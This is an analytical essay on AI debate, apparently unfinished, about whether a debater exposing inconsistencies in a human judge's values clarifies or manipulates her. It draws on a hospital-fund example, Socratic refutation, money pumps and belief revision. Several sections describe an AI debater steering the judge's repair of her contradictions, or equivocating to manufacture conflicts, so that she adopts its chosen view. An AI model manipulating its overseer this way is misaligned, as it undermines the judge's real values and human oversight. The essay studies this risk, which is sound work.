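# Exposing inconsistencies in a human judge's values: clarification or manipulation

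## AI debate, its human judge and the values under dispute

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the method as a route to alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its principal, the person it serves, actually wants. Some of the principal's questions may be about facts and others about values, such as how a charity should spend its money. On a question of value, a debater can show the judge, without introducing any new fact, that she cannot consistently hold all of her own commitments (principles, preferences or verdicts on cases that she has stated or accepted). If she then gives one of them up, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or she may have adopted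 a view that the more skilful debater chose for her.

### The debate procedure

In the simplest version of AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The reward is zero-sum, so training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for which Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

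"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The agents don't list every consideration for and against each place, so the judge sees only one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both agents are strong debaters, their failure to find a better line of argument is evidence about all the paths she didn't see.

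The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In the analogy, a fast algorithm *H* that takes a statement and returns true or false replaces the human. On its own, *H* answers only the questions it can compute directly. If an agent may supply a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the method can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With an opponent, the method can settle whether there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question under debate. More turns make this formula longer, and when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. That class is believed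 to be far larger than the class of problems *H* can solve alone, and it includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

The only completed experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two agents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

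Both the theorem and the digit experiment depend on a right answer that exists before the debate starts. The theorem shows that, for a problem with a definite solution, one can choose a judge under whom optimal play finds that solution. In the experiment, the digits were already labelled, so the correct answers were known.

### Questions without an answer key

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give a second version of the holiday debate. One debater objects that Bali is way too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Unlike the statement about passports, this reply is a claim about the judge, so she has to say whether it is right because no website can confirm it. A debate purely about values repeatedly leads to such claims.

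Irving and Askell take no side on whether some actions are good regardless of what any judge thinks. They argue that such an objective standard, if it exists, is not yet available as a training target, which leaves the things that people themselves consider good. This makes debate hard to test. The method is meant for questions with no other source of truth, because developers could train a system directly on such a source if they had one. Without it, nobody can measure whether a debate ended in the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore want experiments to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

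The Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) includes two stopgaps that Irving suggested for questions of value. An experimenter can pick a case where people are confident about one aspect of the answer. For example, two job applications that differ only in whether the name at the top sounds white or black should get the same treatment, whatever the right treatment is, so a debater who wins by exploiting the name has exposed a failure. Or the experimenter can find two experts who agree and reward one of them for arguing the opposite. Both methods rely on an existing consensus, so they don't help when a judge's own values conflict on a matter where no consensus exists.

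Irving and colleagues recognized some of this difficulty in 2018. They wrote that it is easy to believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". If no external standard makes a sentiment wrong, the obvious candidate is a conflict with the judge's other beliefs. In a factual debate, she can test whether an argument is consistent with itself and with facts she can look up. On a question of pure value, she can test only for consistency, and what she tests includes her own commitments.

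### Reflective equilibrium

Such testing is supposed to lead to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her verdicts on particular cases fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. The idea began in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) recounts Nelson Goodman's 1955 argument that we justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences we accept, and that we correct particular inferences when they break rules we refuse to give up. In this way, a gambler who feels that black is due after a run of reds can come to see that feeling as a mistake.

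John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with "considered judgements", which people make when they are well informed, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that account for those judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either. Norman Daniels developed the distinction between a narrow equilibrium, in which she fits principles to her existing judgements with little outside criticism, and a wide one, in which she also tests them against rival moral theories and her other knowledge of people and societies.

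The 2003 entry gives an example from medicine. Many people start out thinking rationing treatment by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so an age rule applied over whole lifetimes need not leave one person worse off than another. Some of them conclude that age rationing could be acceptable under some conditions. They reach this conclusion by working out what a value they already held implies, and it surprises them.

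Beliefs in reflective equilibrium must be consistent and must also support or explain one another, so resolving one contradiction in debate does not by itself bring the judge to equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that her starting judgements or the course of her reflection may affect the principles she settles on. The method has also stayed mostly informal. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no earlier attempts to state it formally, so an engineer who wants to aim at it has little to build from.

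Irving and Askell nonetheless turned to reflective equilibrium when they tried to define alignment. They observe that people answer questions about their values badly for reasons that include bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through. Suppose that people had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases, and had all the world's knowledge and as long as they liked to think. Alignment could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell equate this with reflective equilibrium. In the interview, Irving described the end state as a conclusion more or less free of inconsistencies, and debate as a practical way of approximating it, since no human being can think for that long. More recently, *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that developers who train language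 models on a written set of principles already follow something close to Rawls's method, though they often leave out the step of revising the principles in response to judgements about cases.

If alignment is defined by reflective equilibrium, then it includes helping a judge resolve a contradiction. But Irving and Askell, who gave that definition, thought it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well-defined for actual people, and expected it at the least to interact with people's biases in complicated ways. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection to picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such being, removing the errors may not uncover a definite answer. Irving added in the interview that he was not sure he trusted reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously". He would refuse to accept, for example, the conclusion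 that humanity should lock in its present values because they are great, and he wanted debaters to be able to win by showing that a question is too uncertain to decide.

Irving and Askell answer their own doubt by arguing that debate need not assume consistent values, because a conversation that aims to convince someone makes sense even if she relies on intuition and emotion. That seems right, but they defend debate by giving up the definition we would need to tell whether it had worked.

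### The hospital fund

A small case makes the difficulty concrete. A hospital has a fund that can pay either for the treatment of one named patient, who will die without it, or for a screening programme that would save five people whom nobody can yet identify. The judge holds three commitments:

1. Every life counts equally.
2. If lives count equally, money should go where it saves the most.
3. The fund should treat the named patient.

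Nobody disputes the numbers. Any two of these commitments are consistent, but all three are not, because equality and the conditional rule together require the money to go to the five. Someone can believe in equality and favour the patient if she denies that equality settles how to spend money. She can accept the rule and favour the patient if she denies that lives count equally. Or she can accept both equality and the rule, and fund the screening.

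More judges would not necessarily help. Irving and colleagues list a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for individual bias, but Irving noted in the interview that a group of entirely rational voters can accept A and B but reject C, even where A and B together imply C. In the hospital case, suppose one judge accepts both equality and the rule and votes for screening, a second accepts only equality and votes for the patient, and a third accepts only the rule and also votes for the patient. Each judge is consistent, but the panel endorses equality, the rule and the patient, each by two votes to one, even though equality and the rule together imply screening.

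In the example of the single judge, one debater argues for the patient and the other for screening. Partway through, the debater for screening points out that the judge's three commitments conflict, which the judge had not noticed. She thinks it over, withdraws her support for the patient and awards the debate to screening. Withdrawing that support is a repair, a change to her commitments that removes the inconsistency, but she could have chosen a different repair.

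On one reading, the debater has clarified what the judge wanted. It told her nothing false and used only values she already held, and she decided what to do once she saw them together. She would have found the same conflict herself with more time and a clearer head, and a person who learns that she has been contradicting herself is better placed to say what she wants. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, favours debate on largely similar grounds, because debate makes room for deliberation in the style of reflective equilibrium, which the essay compares to a Socratic monologue with oneself.

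On the other reading, the debater has manipulated her. Consistency required her to give up one of her conflicting judgments but didn't determine which. The debater, rewarded only for winning, chose which of her many conflicts to raise and when, and framed it so that the verdict for the patient looked like the mistake. It may have done this using only true statements. If an equally skilful opponent had raised the conflict first and presented the spending rule as the mistake, she might have kept the verdict for the patient and felt just as sure that she had finally seen what she believed. Her final view would then depend on which debater steered her better, even though she would think it was her own.

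## How questioning and money pumps expose an inconsistency

In the hospital case, the debater arguing for screening could have made its point by asking the judge three questions. Does every life count equally? If so, should money go where it saves the most lives? Then why should the fund treat the named patient? People have used this kind of questioning since Socrates, and philosophers still disagree about what it proves. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, use a related argument about preferences called the money pump. In a money pump, a person with inconsistent preferences finds each trade in a series acceptable, but the trades together leave her with a sure loss.

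### The elenchus

Socrates refuted people using premises they accepted. Scholars call this method the elenchus, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Gregory Vlastos, whose 1983 article shaped the modern discussion, set two conditions on it, which Haslanger summarises in *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*. The person answering must sincerely believe the thesis under discussion, and the questioner must refute it only by deriving its negation from beliefs that both have agreed on.

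Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, breaks the questioning into steps. In the hospital case they run as follows:

1. The judge asserts *p*, that the fund should treat the named patient.
2. In answer to further questions, she grants *q*, that every life counts equally, and *r*, that if lives count equally, money should go where it saves the most.
3. The debater points out that *q* and *r*, together with the undisputed numbers, imply not-*p*.
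4. The debater concludes that *p*, *q* and *r* cannot all be true.

The questioner may use a premise only if the person being questioned believes it, even if it is true or sensible people accept it. In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates wants to use the premise that an unskilled man who dives into a well is braver than a skilled diver who does the same, and he treats it as admissible if and only if Laches believes it. Benson adds that the person must also recognise the belief as his own. If it merely follows from other things he believes, Socrates has to take him through the derivation before using it. By the same standard, a debater that claims the judge believes the spending rule deep down has to get her to see that she does.

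People rarely respond to an exposed inconsistency by changing their minds in an orderly way. Benson finds that Socrates examines a claim to wisdom from 21 of the 34 people he talks to in the relevant dialogues. Socrates confirms none of these claims, and only seven of the 21 come to accept that they are ignorant. Others revise their answer, offer a new one, insist that they know but can't put it into words, give way to another speaker or leave annoyed.

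### Vlastos's problem

Vlastos thought that Socrates wanted more than the conclusion in step 4. As *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020) summarises his reading, Socrates claims to prove the other person's moral thesis false with a single argument. But the argument only proves that the thesis conflicts with other things the person has said. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports the problem as the question of why both speakers abandon the original thesis and accept its negation when nobody has refuted the thesis itself. Donald Davidson, in the London Review of Books' *Plato's Philosopher*, agreed that, viewed logically, the elenchus only demonstrates that a set of propositions is inconsistent.

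The hospital case has three valid arguments in it, all drawn from the same conflict:

- From *q* and *r*, infer not-*p*: the fund should not treat the named patient.
- From *p* and *r*, infer not-*q*: lives do not count equally.
- From *p* and *q*, infer not-*r*: equality does not settle where money should go.

Each argument takes two of the judge's commitments as premises and rejects the third. There is no logical reason to prefer one argument over the others. The verdict for the patient seems to be the claim under attack only because the debater asked for it first and treated the other two commitments as agreed. A debater arguing for the patient could attack the spending rule in the same way.

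Vlastos concluded that, to get from a conflict between beliefs to the falsehood of one of them, Socrates must have assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. If that is right, a patient questioner can always find beliefs the person already holds that count against the error. The person could still keep the false belief and discard a true one, and the questioner would then have to find another conflict. Davidson was more hopeful about the method in the long run. He thought that Plato lost faith in other routes to certain truth and returned to a refined form of the elenchus as a way of reaching truth through consistency.

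Benson denies that Socrates had the ambition that Vlastos attributed to him. Socrates requires only that the person believe the premises and the thesis, so he has no grounds for trusting the premises more than the thesis. He can conclude only that the premises and the thesis are not all true. Benson considers the objection that people believe some of their answers more firmly than others. Charmides, for example, first gives his own answer when asked what temperance is, but by his third attempt he is repeating something he has heard from others. The objection would matter if Socrates treated firmness of belief as evidence of truth, but Benson finds no sign that he does.

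On this reading, Socrates learns that the person lacks the wisdom he claimed, since a wise person's beliefs would fit together. Similarly, a debater who exposes the judge's conflict has shown that she can't yet say what her values require in the hospital case, but it hasn't shown that they require screening.

### Polus and Callicles

Plato's *Gorgias* contains a dispute about whether a refuted person ever held the views that refuted him. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, says that suffering injustice is worse than doing it. Socrates replies that Polus and everybody else already believe the reverse, which Polus denies.

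Socrates can say this because, as Benson explains, he thinks a person believes whatever follows from the beliefs they acknowledge. Benson calls this an expansive conception of belief, and it has odd results. It gives everyone infinitely many beliefs, most of which they will never notice or act on. It also gives Polus two opposite beliefs about injustice, since Socrates doesn't deny that Polus believes what he says he believes.

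Polus thinks that doing injustice is better for a person than suffering it, but he grants that it is more shameful. He then agrees that one thing is more shameful than another because it is more painful, more harmful, or both. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful, and therefore worse. Polus gives in, though he later tells Socrates that the consequences seem absurd to him, even if they fit his earlier admissions. Socrates answers that they must either undo those admissions or accept what follows from them. Socrates states the choice correctly, but Polus never goes back to reconsider what he admitted.

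Callicles, who has been listening, thinks Polus should not have conceded that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it. He thinks Polus did so only because he was ashamed to say what he thought in front of other people. Without that concession, the argument can't start. Callicles also accuses Socrates of switching between two standards. He holds that doing injustice is more shameful by convention but suffering it is more shameful by nature, and he says that when someone speaks of convention, Socrates asks his next question about nature.

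A human judge could make the same complaint. Few people would want to deny on the record that every life counts equally. If the judge grants this because denying it sounds monstrous, the debater has found a conflict between what she thinks and what she felt able to say, and revising her other views to fit the concession will lead her away from what she thinks. But shame can also hide a belief that a person really has. Benson notes two passages in the *Protagoras* where Protagoras disowns a claim, apparently less because he rejects it than because he would be ashamed to admit it. Someone who sees only the judge's embarrassment can't tell whether she has granted something she doubts or is reluctant to admit something she believes.

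### A record of commitments

Polus had trouble partly because there was no agreed way to take back an answer. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, who launched the modern formal study of dialogue in 1970, supplied rules for doing so. He gave each speaker a commitment store, a running list of the statements the speaker has to answer for. When one speaker asserts something, it goes into both stores, and the listener has to object to remove it from hers. A commitment need not be a belief, so Polus's admission about shame would be in his store whether or not he meant it.

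Hamblin didn't require the stores to be consistent. If a speaker's store contains both a statement and its negation, the other speaker may demand that she resolve the conflict. She must then withdraw one of the two, but she chooses which.

The judge's commitments in the hospital case don't include a statement and its direct negation, so before the debater can use this rule, it has to lead her to concede that the fund should not treat the patient, which follows from equality and the spending rule. She is then committed to both *p* and not-*p*. If she withdraws not-*p* but keeps *q* and *r*, the conflict remains, because the debater can derive not-*p* again. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who extended Hamblin's approach in 1995, dealt with this kind of case. In their systems, someone who withdraws a statement that still follows from her other commitments must also withdraw enough of those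 commitments that it no longer follows. They also allowed for commitments that a speaker has without openly acknowledging them, which is close to what Socrates attributes to Polus.

Walton and Krabbe described a permissive kind of dialogue, in which speakers may take back most of what they have said, and a rigorous kind, in which concessions are binding. Rigorous rules make sense for the two AI debaters, since a debater that can drop any claim that becomes awkward is very hard to beat. They make much less sense for the judge, who isn't trying to win and may have granted the spending rule early on because it sounded harmless. If she can't withdraw it once she sees where it leads, a debater can determine the outcome by collecting innocent-looking concessions early. She still has to change something, though, or she would learn nothing from seeing the conflict.

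### Questioning the debaters

Debaters can also question each other. Some versions of AI debate include a form of cross-examination to catch a debater that uses an ambiguous phrase and, when challenged, picks whichever meaning is convenient.

Suppose a debater wants to persuade the judge that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when in fact there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It claims that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. It defends whichever count its opponent disputes, listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. It has counted 5 twice by reading "between" in whatever way suits it. Under cross-examination, the opponent may ask a copy of the debater, which has seen only the earlier part of the exchange, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy can't know which answer will help the debater later. If it answers as the debater does, the opponent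 attacks the step that this answer makes false. If it answers differently, the opponent shows the judge both answers.

This resembles the elenchus, since the opponent uses a debater's own words against it, but the consequences for the judge are different. When a debater contradicts itself, she learns that its argument depends on a false or shifting statement, and she can mark it down without changing any of her own views. If she must assume under the rules that at least one debater is honest, she can also award the debate to the other side. Vlastos's problem matters little here, because she can stop relying on the debater's argument without knowing which of its two statements is false.

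When a debater exposes a conflict in the judge's own commitments, she can't resolve it by lowering a debater's score, because she was using those commitments to assess the debate. The conflict isn't evidence of bad faith either, since she didn't state her commitments to win a debate. Cross-examination may help her indirectly, because a debater can use it to establish what its opponent meant by a word in the argument that produced the conflict. But it doesn't tell her which of her commitments to give up.

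### Manufactured conflicts

A debater that can equivocate about primes can also equivocate about the judge's values. Suppose she said that every life counts equally, and meant that nobody matters less because of who they are. She accepts *q* in that sense, but the debater has given her no good reason to accept *r*, because the spending rule is most plausible if "equally" means that each life adds the same amount to a total. She might accept *r* if the word meant that, but she never agreed to *q* in that sense. Since she doesn't accept both claims under either meaning, the conflict is only in the wording.

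In an article earlier than the one on the elenchus, Vlastos found a similar shift in the argument against Polus. Socrates introduces pleasure by saying that beautiful bodies please the people who look at them. To be consistent, he should say that shameful things pain the people who look at them. Instead he asks whether doing injustice hurts the person who does it more than suffering it hurts the victim. Polus might well have answered that doing injustice is more painful to watch, which would have explained why it is more shameful without making it worse for the person who does it.

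Another way to manufacture a conflict is to treat a rule of thumb as if it had no exceptions. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the suggestion that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. He asks whether a man who borrowed weapons from a friend should return them after the friend has gone mad. Nobody thinks he should. The case is a fair objection to a definition of justice, but not to the view that people should usually return what they borrow. Someone who holds that view has no reason to reconsider either it or her verdict on the weapons. The judge may likewise hold the spending rule only as good advice for most budgets. However, a person can protect any rule from any objection by saying afterwards that she only meant it in general, so her claim is more credible if she made it before she saw the difficult case.

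A debater can also leave out a difference that the judge cares about. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. But the traveller may want to avoid being a coward, and staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. "Staying at home" therefore covers two outcomes. Once we describe them separately, his preferences form an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: staying at home without cowardice, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

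A judge who faces a charge of inconsistency can appeal to differences of this kind, and sometimes she will be right to. But if every difference counted, nobody could ever be inconsistent, because a person could always describe two cases finely enough to make them different. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. On that test, cowardice can count as a difference, but the mere fact that another option was available cannot. The principle keeps the charge of inconsistency meaningful, but makes it depend on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. In the hospital case, the debaters may disagree about whether being able to name the patient is a morally relevant difference between her and the five or a bias.

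### A money pump at one euro a trade

The judge may also have inconsistent preferences without having stated any principle. Davidson helped devise the standard argument against such preferences thirty years before he described the logic of the elenchus. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) traces the argument to work that Davidson published with J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

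Gustafsson presents the money-pump argument as a story about a university dean in 1955. A candidate can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when it costs him $500 in salary, but the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

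A judge could easily have preferences about the hospital fund that form a cycle. Suppose there are three plans. Plan A treats the named patient. Plan B treats three patients whom the doctors know only by their case numbers. Plan C is the screening programme, which would save five people whom nobody can identify. The judge cares more about people the more identifiable they are. To her, two extra lives don't outweigh one step down in identifiability, but four extra lives do outweigh two steps. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

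The fund is committed to plan A, and she has 10 euros. An administrator offers to change the plan for 1 euro each time. She accepts each offer because she thinks each improvement is worth more than 1 euro.

| Trade | Plan after the trade | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 euros |
| A for C | C | 9 euros |
| C for B | B | 8 euros |
| B for A | A | 7 euros |

She has paid 3 euros to return to where she began. Two more rounds would leave her with plan A and 1 euro. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describe a similar cycle at one penny a swap and warn that the argument has a serious flaw in this simple form.

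### Foresight

In the table, the judge treats each offer as if it were the only one she will get. An administrator who knows more than the judge about later offers might take money from even a fully rational judge. Gustafsson therefore requires a proper money pump to work against someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance.

The simple pump fails this requirement. A judge who knows about all three trades can reason backwards from the last one. If she holds plan B with 8 euros, she will pay 1 euro to get plan A, leaving her with 7. So when she holds plan C with 9 euros, accepting plan B would lead to plan A with 7 euros. She prefers plan C with 9, so she will stop there. Her choice at the start is therefore between plan A with 10 euros and plan C with 9, and she takes plan C. She has not been exploited, because she paid 1 euro for something she prefers.

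Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with a pump that works even if she foresees it, because a persistent trader keeps making offers after she refuses. The weak point in the reasoning is its assumption that she would act rationally, and trust herself to go on doing so, even in situations she could reach only by having already acted irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), which Rabinowicz wrote with Gustafsson, needs only a weaker assumption because it uses a series of offers in which each recommended choice ends the trading.

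Gustafsson calls one pump of this kind the Upfront Money Pump. In the hospital case it would go like this. The judge again has plan A and 10 euros, and she knows the following offers in advance:

1. She may pay 1 euro to keep plan A for good. If she pays, the trading ends.
2. If she refuses, she may change from plan A to plan B for nothing. If she accepts, the trading ends.
3. If she refuses again, she may change from plan A to plan C for nothing. If she refuses this as well, she keeps plan A and all her money.

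If she is offered plan C, she will take it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing plan B would therefore leave her with plan C, and since she prefers B to C, she will accept plan B. So her first choice is between plan A with 9 euros and plan B with 10. She pays the euro because she values A over B by more than that. She ends up with plan A and 9 euros, although she could have kept plan A and 10 euros by turning down every offer.

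One euro is a small loss, but Gustafsson describes a longer series in which the person loses more than a million dollars, provided that small changes in money don't change her preferences. He accepts that her opening choice seems rational given what she prefers. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents her from ending up with plan A and 10 euros.

### Refusing to trade

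The obvious advice to the judge is to refuse all three offers, which she is free to do. In practice, she will probably never meet such an administrator. Gustafsson sets this practical point aside because he thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. He spends longer on a firm plan to refuse, which decision theorists call resolute choice.

He distinguishes six versions of it. Suppose the judge has adopted the plan and is then offered C. If she still prefers C to A and refuses, she is choosing the option she likes less at that moment, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences, so that she no longer prefers C to A, she avoids the money pump by giving up her circular preferences. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." If adopting the plan has made her unable to accept,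 she is no longer facing the original series of offers, in which she could accept.

She might instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, so plan A combined with having stuck to her decision is better than plan C. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now. He admits that this is a substantive restriction on what a rational person may want. This reply is also his least convincing when the person is a judge of values. Many people think that standing by a decision matters, and a judge who wants to find out what she values can hardly rule that out before she starts.

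Other philosophers doubt that losing money would prove the judge irrational. Sobel had earlier argued that some cyclical preferences can be reasonable, and *Money Pumps* treats the inability to choose resolutely as a misfortune rather than a fault. Levy considers the opposite possibility, that a person protects herself from exploitation without removing whatever is irrational about her preferences. He argues that a newer version of the pump, which drops the sequence of trades over time to avoid this objection, faces a similar one. If either of them is right, the lost euros are at most a sign that something is wrong with the judge's preferences, and a debater who wants to convince her that she has made a mistake has to say what the mistake is.

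### Incomplete preferences

A different judge might not have circular preferences. Asked to compare the patient with the screening programme, she says that she can't rank either above the other, but that she doesn't find them equally good. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. In his test, taking 1 euro away from one option would make an indifferent judge prefer the other, but a judge with a gap might still be unable to rank them.

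Such a judge may also lose money and gain nothing. Suppose she starts with the patient and 10 euros and is offered a free change to screening. She has no preference either way, so she may accept. She is then offered a change back for 1 euro. She doesn't prefer screening with 10 euros to the patient with 9, so she may accept again, which leaves her where she began, less 1 euro. But she doesn't have to accept either offer, so the administrator can't count on the money and may only change her plan for free. She can also protect herself by following a rule of caution and staying with the patient at the start, because switching could lead to something worse than she has now and can't lead to anything she prefers.

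Gustafsson constructs a longer series in which following that cautious rule forces a person with a gap to pay at the start. He concludes that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disagrees. He argues against a claim made among AI safety researchers that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy axioms of this kind. He observes that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions, and he thinks a crucial one is likely false. He also suggests that the person with a gap never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, the judge who moved from the patient with 10 euros to screening would refuse to go back to the patient with 9. She never has to act against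 a preference, because she didn't prefer the patient with 9 euros to what she had.

The policy conflicts with what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, a principle on which his pumps rely. It holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options a person can still reach, not on those she has left behind. For Gustafsson, the patient with 10 euros is a sunk cost. A critic could add that a judge who always follows the policy has in effect acquired a preference for screening over the patient with 9 euros, and so has begun to fill the gap. The critic may be right, but she acquired that preference because of the order in which the offers came, so it is little evidence of how she ranked the patient and the screening programme before the offers.

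### From a sure loss to a repair

Cubitt and Sugden (2001) proved in *On money pumps* that people can be safe from money pumps without having consistent preferences. Under their formal definition, behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps, and also meet a further requirement they call maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two more conditions to get choices that follow a single ranking. A debater therefore can't argue that the judge must adopt a consistent ranking to keep her money safe.

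Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences also depends on the judge accepting its premises. She has to agree that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free, that she would pay at least something for whatever she prefers, and that she should reason backwards and ignore options that are no longer open to her. She must also agree that preferences are irrational if they would force her into an irrational choice in any possible situation. If she accepts all this, she should also accept that it is irrational to keep preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. She still doesn't know which of these preferences to change, since reversing any one of them would break the circle.

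Gustafsson also stipulates that the person's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last, but in a debate they may change. Suppose the judge says at the outset that she prefers A to B and B to C, and after an hour of argument says she prefers C to A. A debater can present these answers as a circle when she may only have changed her mind. Before accusing her of inconsistency, the debater has to ask her for all three comparisons again.

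## Which commitment gives way when several could

The judge in the hospital case can remove her inconsistency by giving up any one of her three commitments. The two she keeps determine what the fund pays for.

| She gives up | She keeps | The fund pays for |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict for the patient | Equality and the spending rule | Screening |
| Equality | The spending rule and the verdict | The patient |
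| The spending rule | Equality and the verdict | The patient |

The judge can't give up one commitment just by suspending judgment on it, because the two she keeps imply that it is false. For example, she can stay undecided about equality only if she also gives up the rule or the verdict.

Two of the three repairs favor the patient, but that doesn't make the patient a better answer, because the count depends on how the commitments are worded. A debater could merge equality and the spending rule into one commitment, "Because lives count equally, money should go where it saves the most," which would leave one repair for each side. Or the debater could split the spending rule into "If lives count equally, saving more of them does more good" and "Money should go where it does the most good." Three repairs would then favor the patient, and still only one would favor screening.

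### Qualified repairs

The judge can also keep a commitment in a weaker form. Suppose she considers three ways to weaken one, and then learns that next year the same screening budget would save twenty people instead of five.

| Qualified commitment | Screening saves five | Screening saves twenty |
|---|---|---|
| The fund should treat the patient unless the same money would save more people | Screening | Screening |
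| If lives count equally, money should go where it saves the most, provided it saves at least ten times as many | The patient | Screening |
| If lives count equally, money should go where it saves the most, unless someone already in the hospital's care will die without it | The patient | The patient |

She could also keep the verdict for the patient by qualifying equality so that lives count equally only among people the hospital has already admitted.

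Such qualifications are endless, and two that agree about this year's fund may disagree about next year's. A verdict for the patient doesn't show which one the judge has adopted, and she may not know herself. If a debater words the exception for her, she may accept it because it gives the right answer in this case, and so adopt a view about twenty people that she has never considered.

### Reversing one preference in a cycle

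The judge with circular preferences has a similar choice. She prefers plan A (the named patient) to plan B (three patients known by their case numbers), plan B to plan C (screening), and plan C to plan A. If she reverses any one of these preferences, the three form a consistent ranking.

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking | Plan the fund adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
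| B over C | C, A, B | C |
| C over A | A, B, C | A |

Each reversal puts a different plan first, so whoever chooses which comparison to reverse also chooses the winning plan. The plan that used to lose that comparison moves to the top, and the plan that used to win it moves to the bottom.

A debater for screening only has to persuade the judge that a case number is too weak a reason to let two people die, which reverses her preference for B over C. Her other two preferences then put screening first. She already prefers screening to the named patient, so the debater never has to argue that point. A debater for the named patient would instead attack her preference for C over A and leave B over C alone.

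The judge's three original preferences form a cycle, and reversing any one of them produces a ranking. Each of these three rankings keeps two of her preferences, so she can't choose between them by asking which one changes her least. Three comparisons with two possible answers each give eight patterns, of which two are cycles and six are rankings. The other three rankings require two reversals.

Declaring a tie doesn't remove the inconsistency either. If she decides that A and B are equally good but still prefers B to C, she ought to prefer A to C, yet she prefers C to A.

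### Belief revision and entrenchment

Logicians have a general theory of this kind of choice. It describes how a person should change her beliefs when she has to give one up. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and people usually call it AGM after their initials.

Let *K* be the set of her beliefs and *φ* the sentence she has to stop believing. Deleting *φ* may not be enough, because her other beliefs may imply it. So the theory considers every subset of *K* that doesn't imply *φ* and is as large as possible, in the sense that adding back any other member of *K* would imply *φ* again. Logicians write the collection of these subsets as *K* ⊥ *φ*. A selection function, *γ*, picks one or more of them, and she keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share:

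*K* ÷ *φ* = ⋂ *γ*(*K* ⊥ *φ*)

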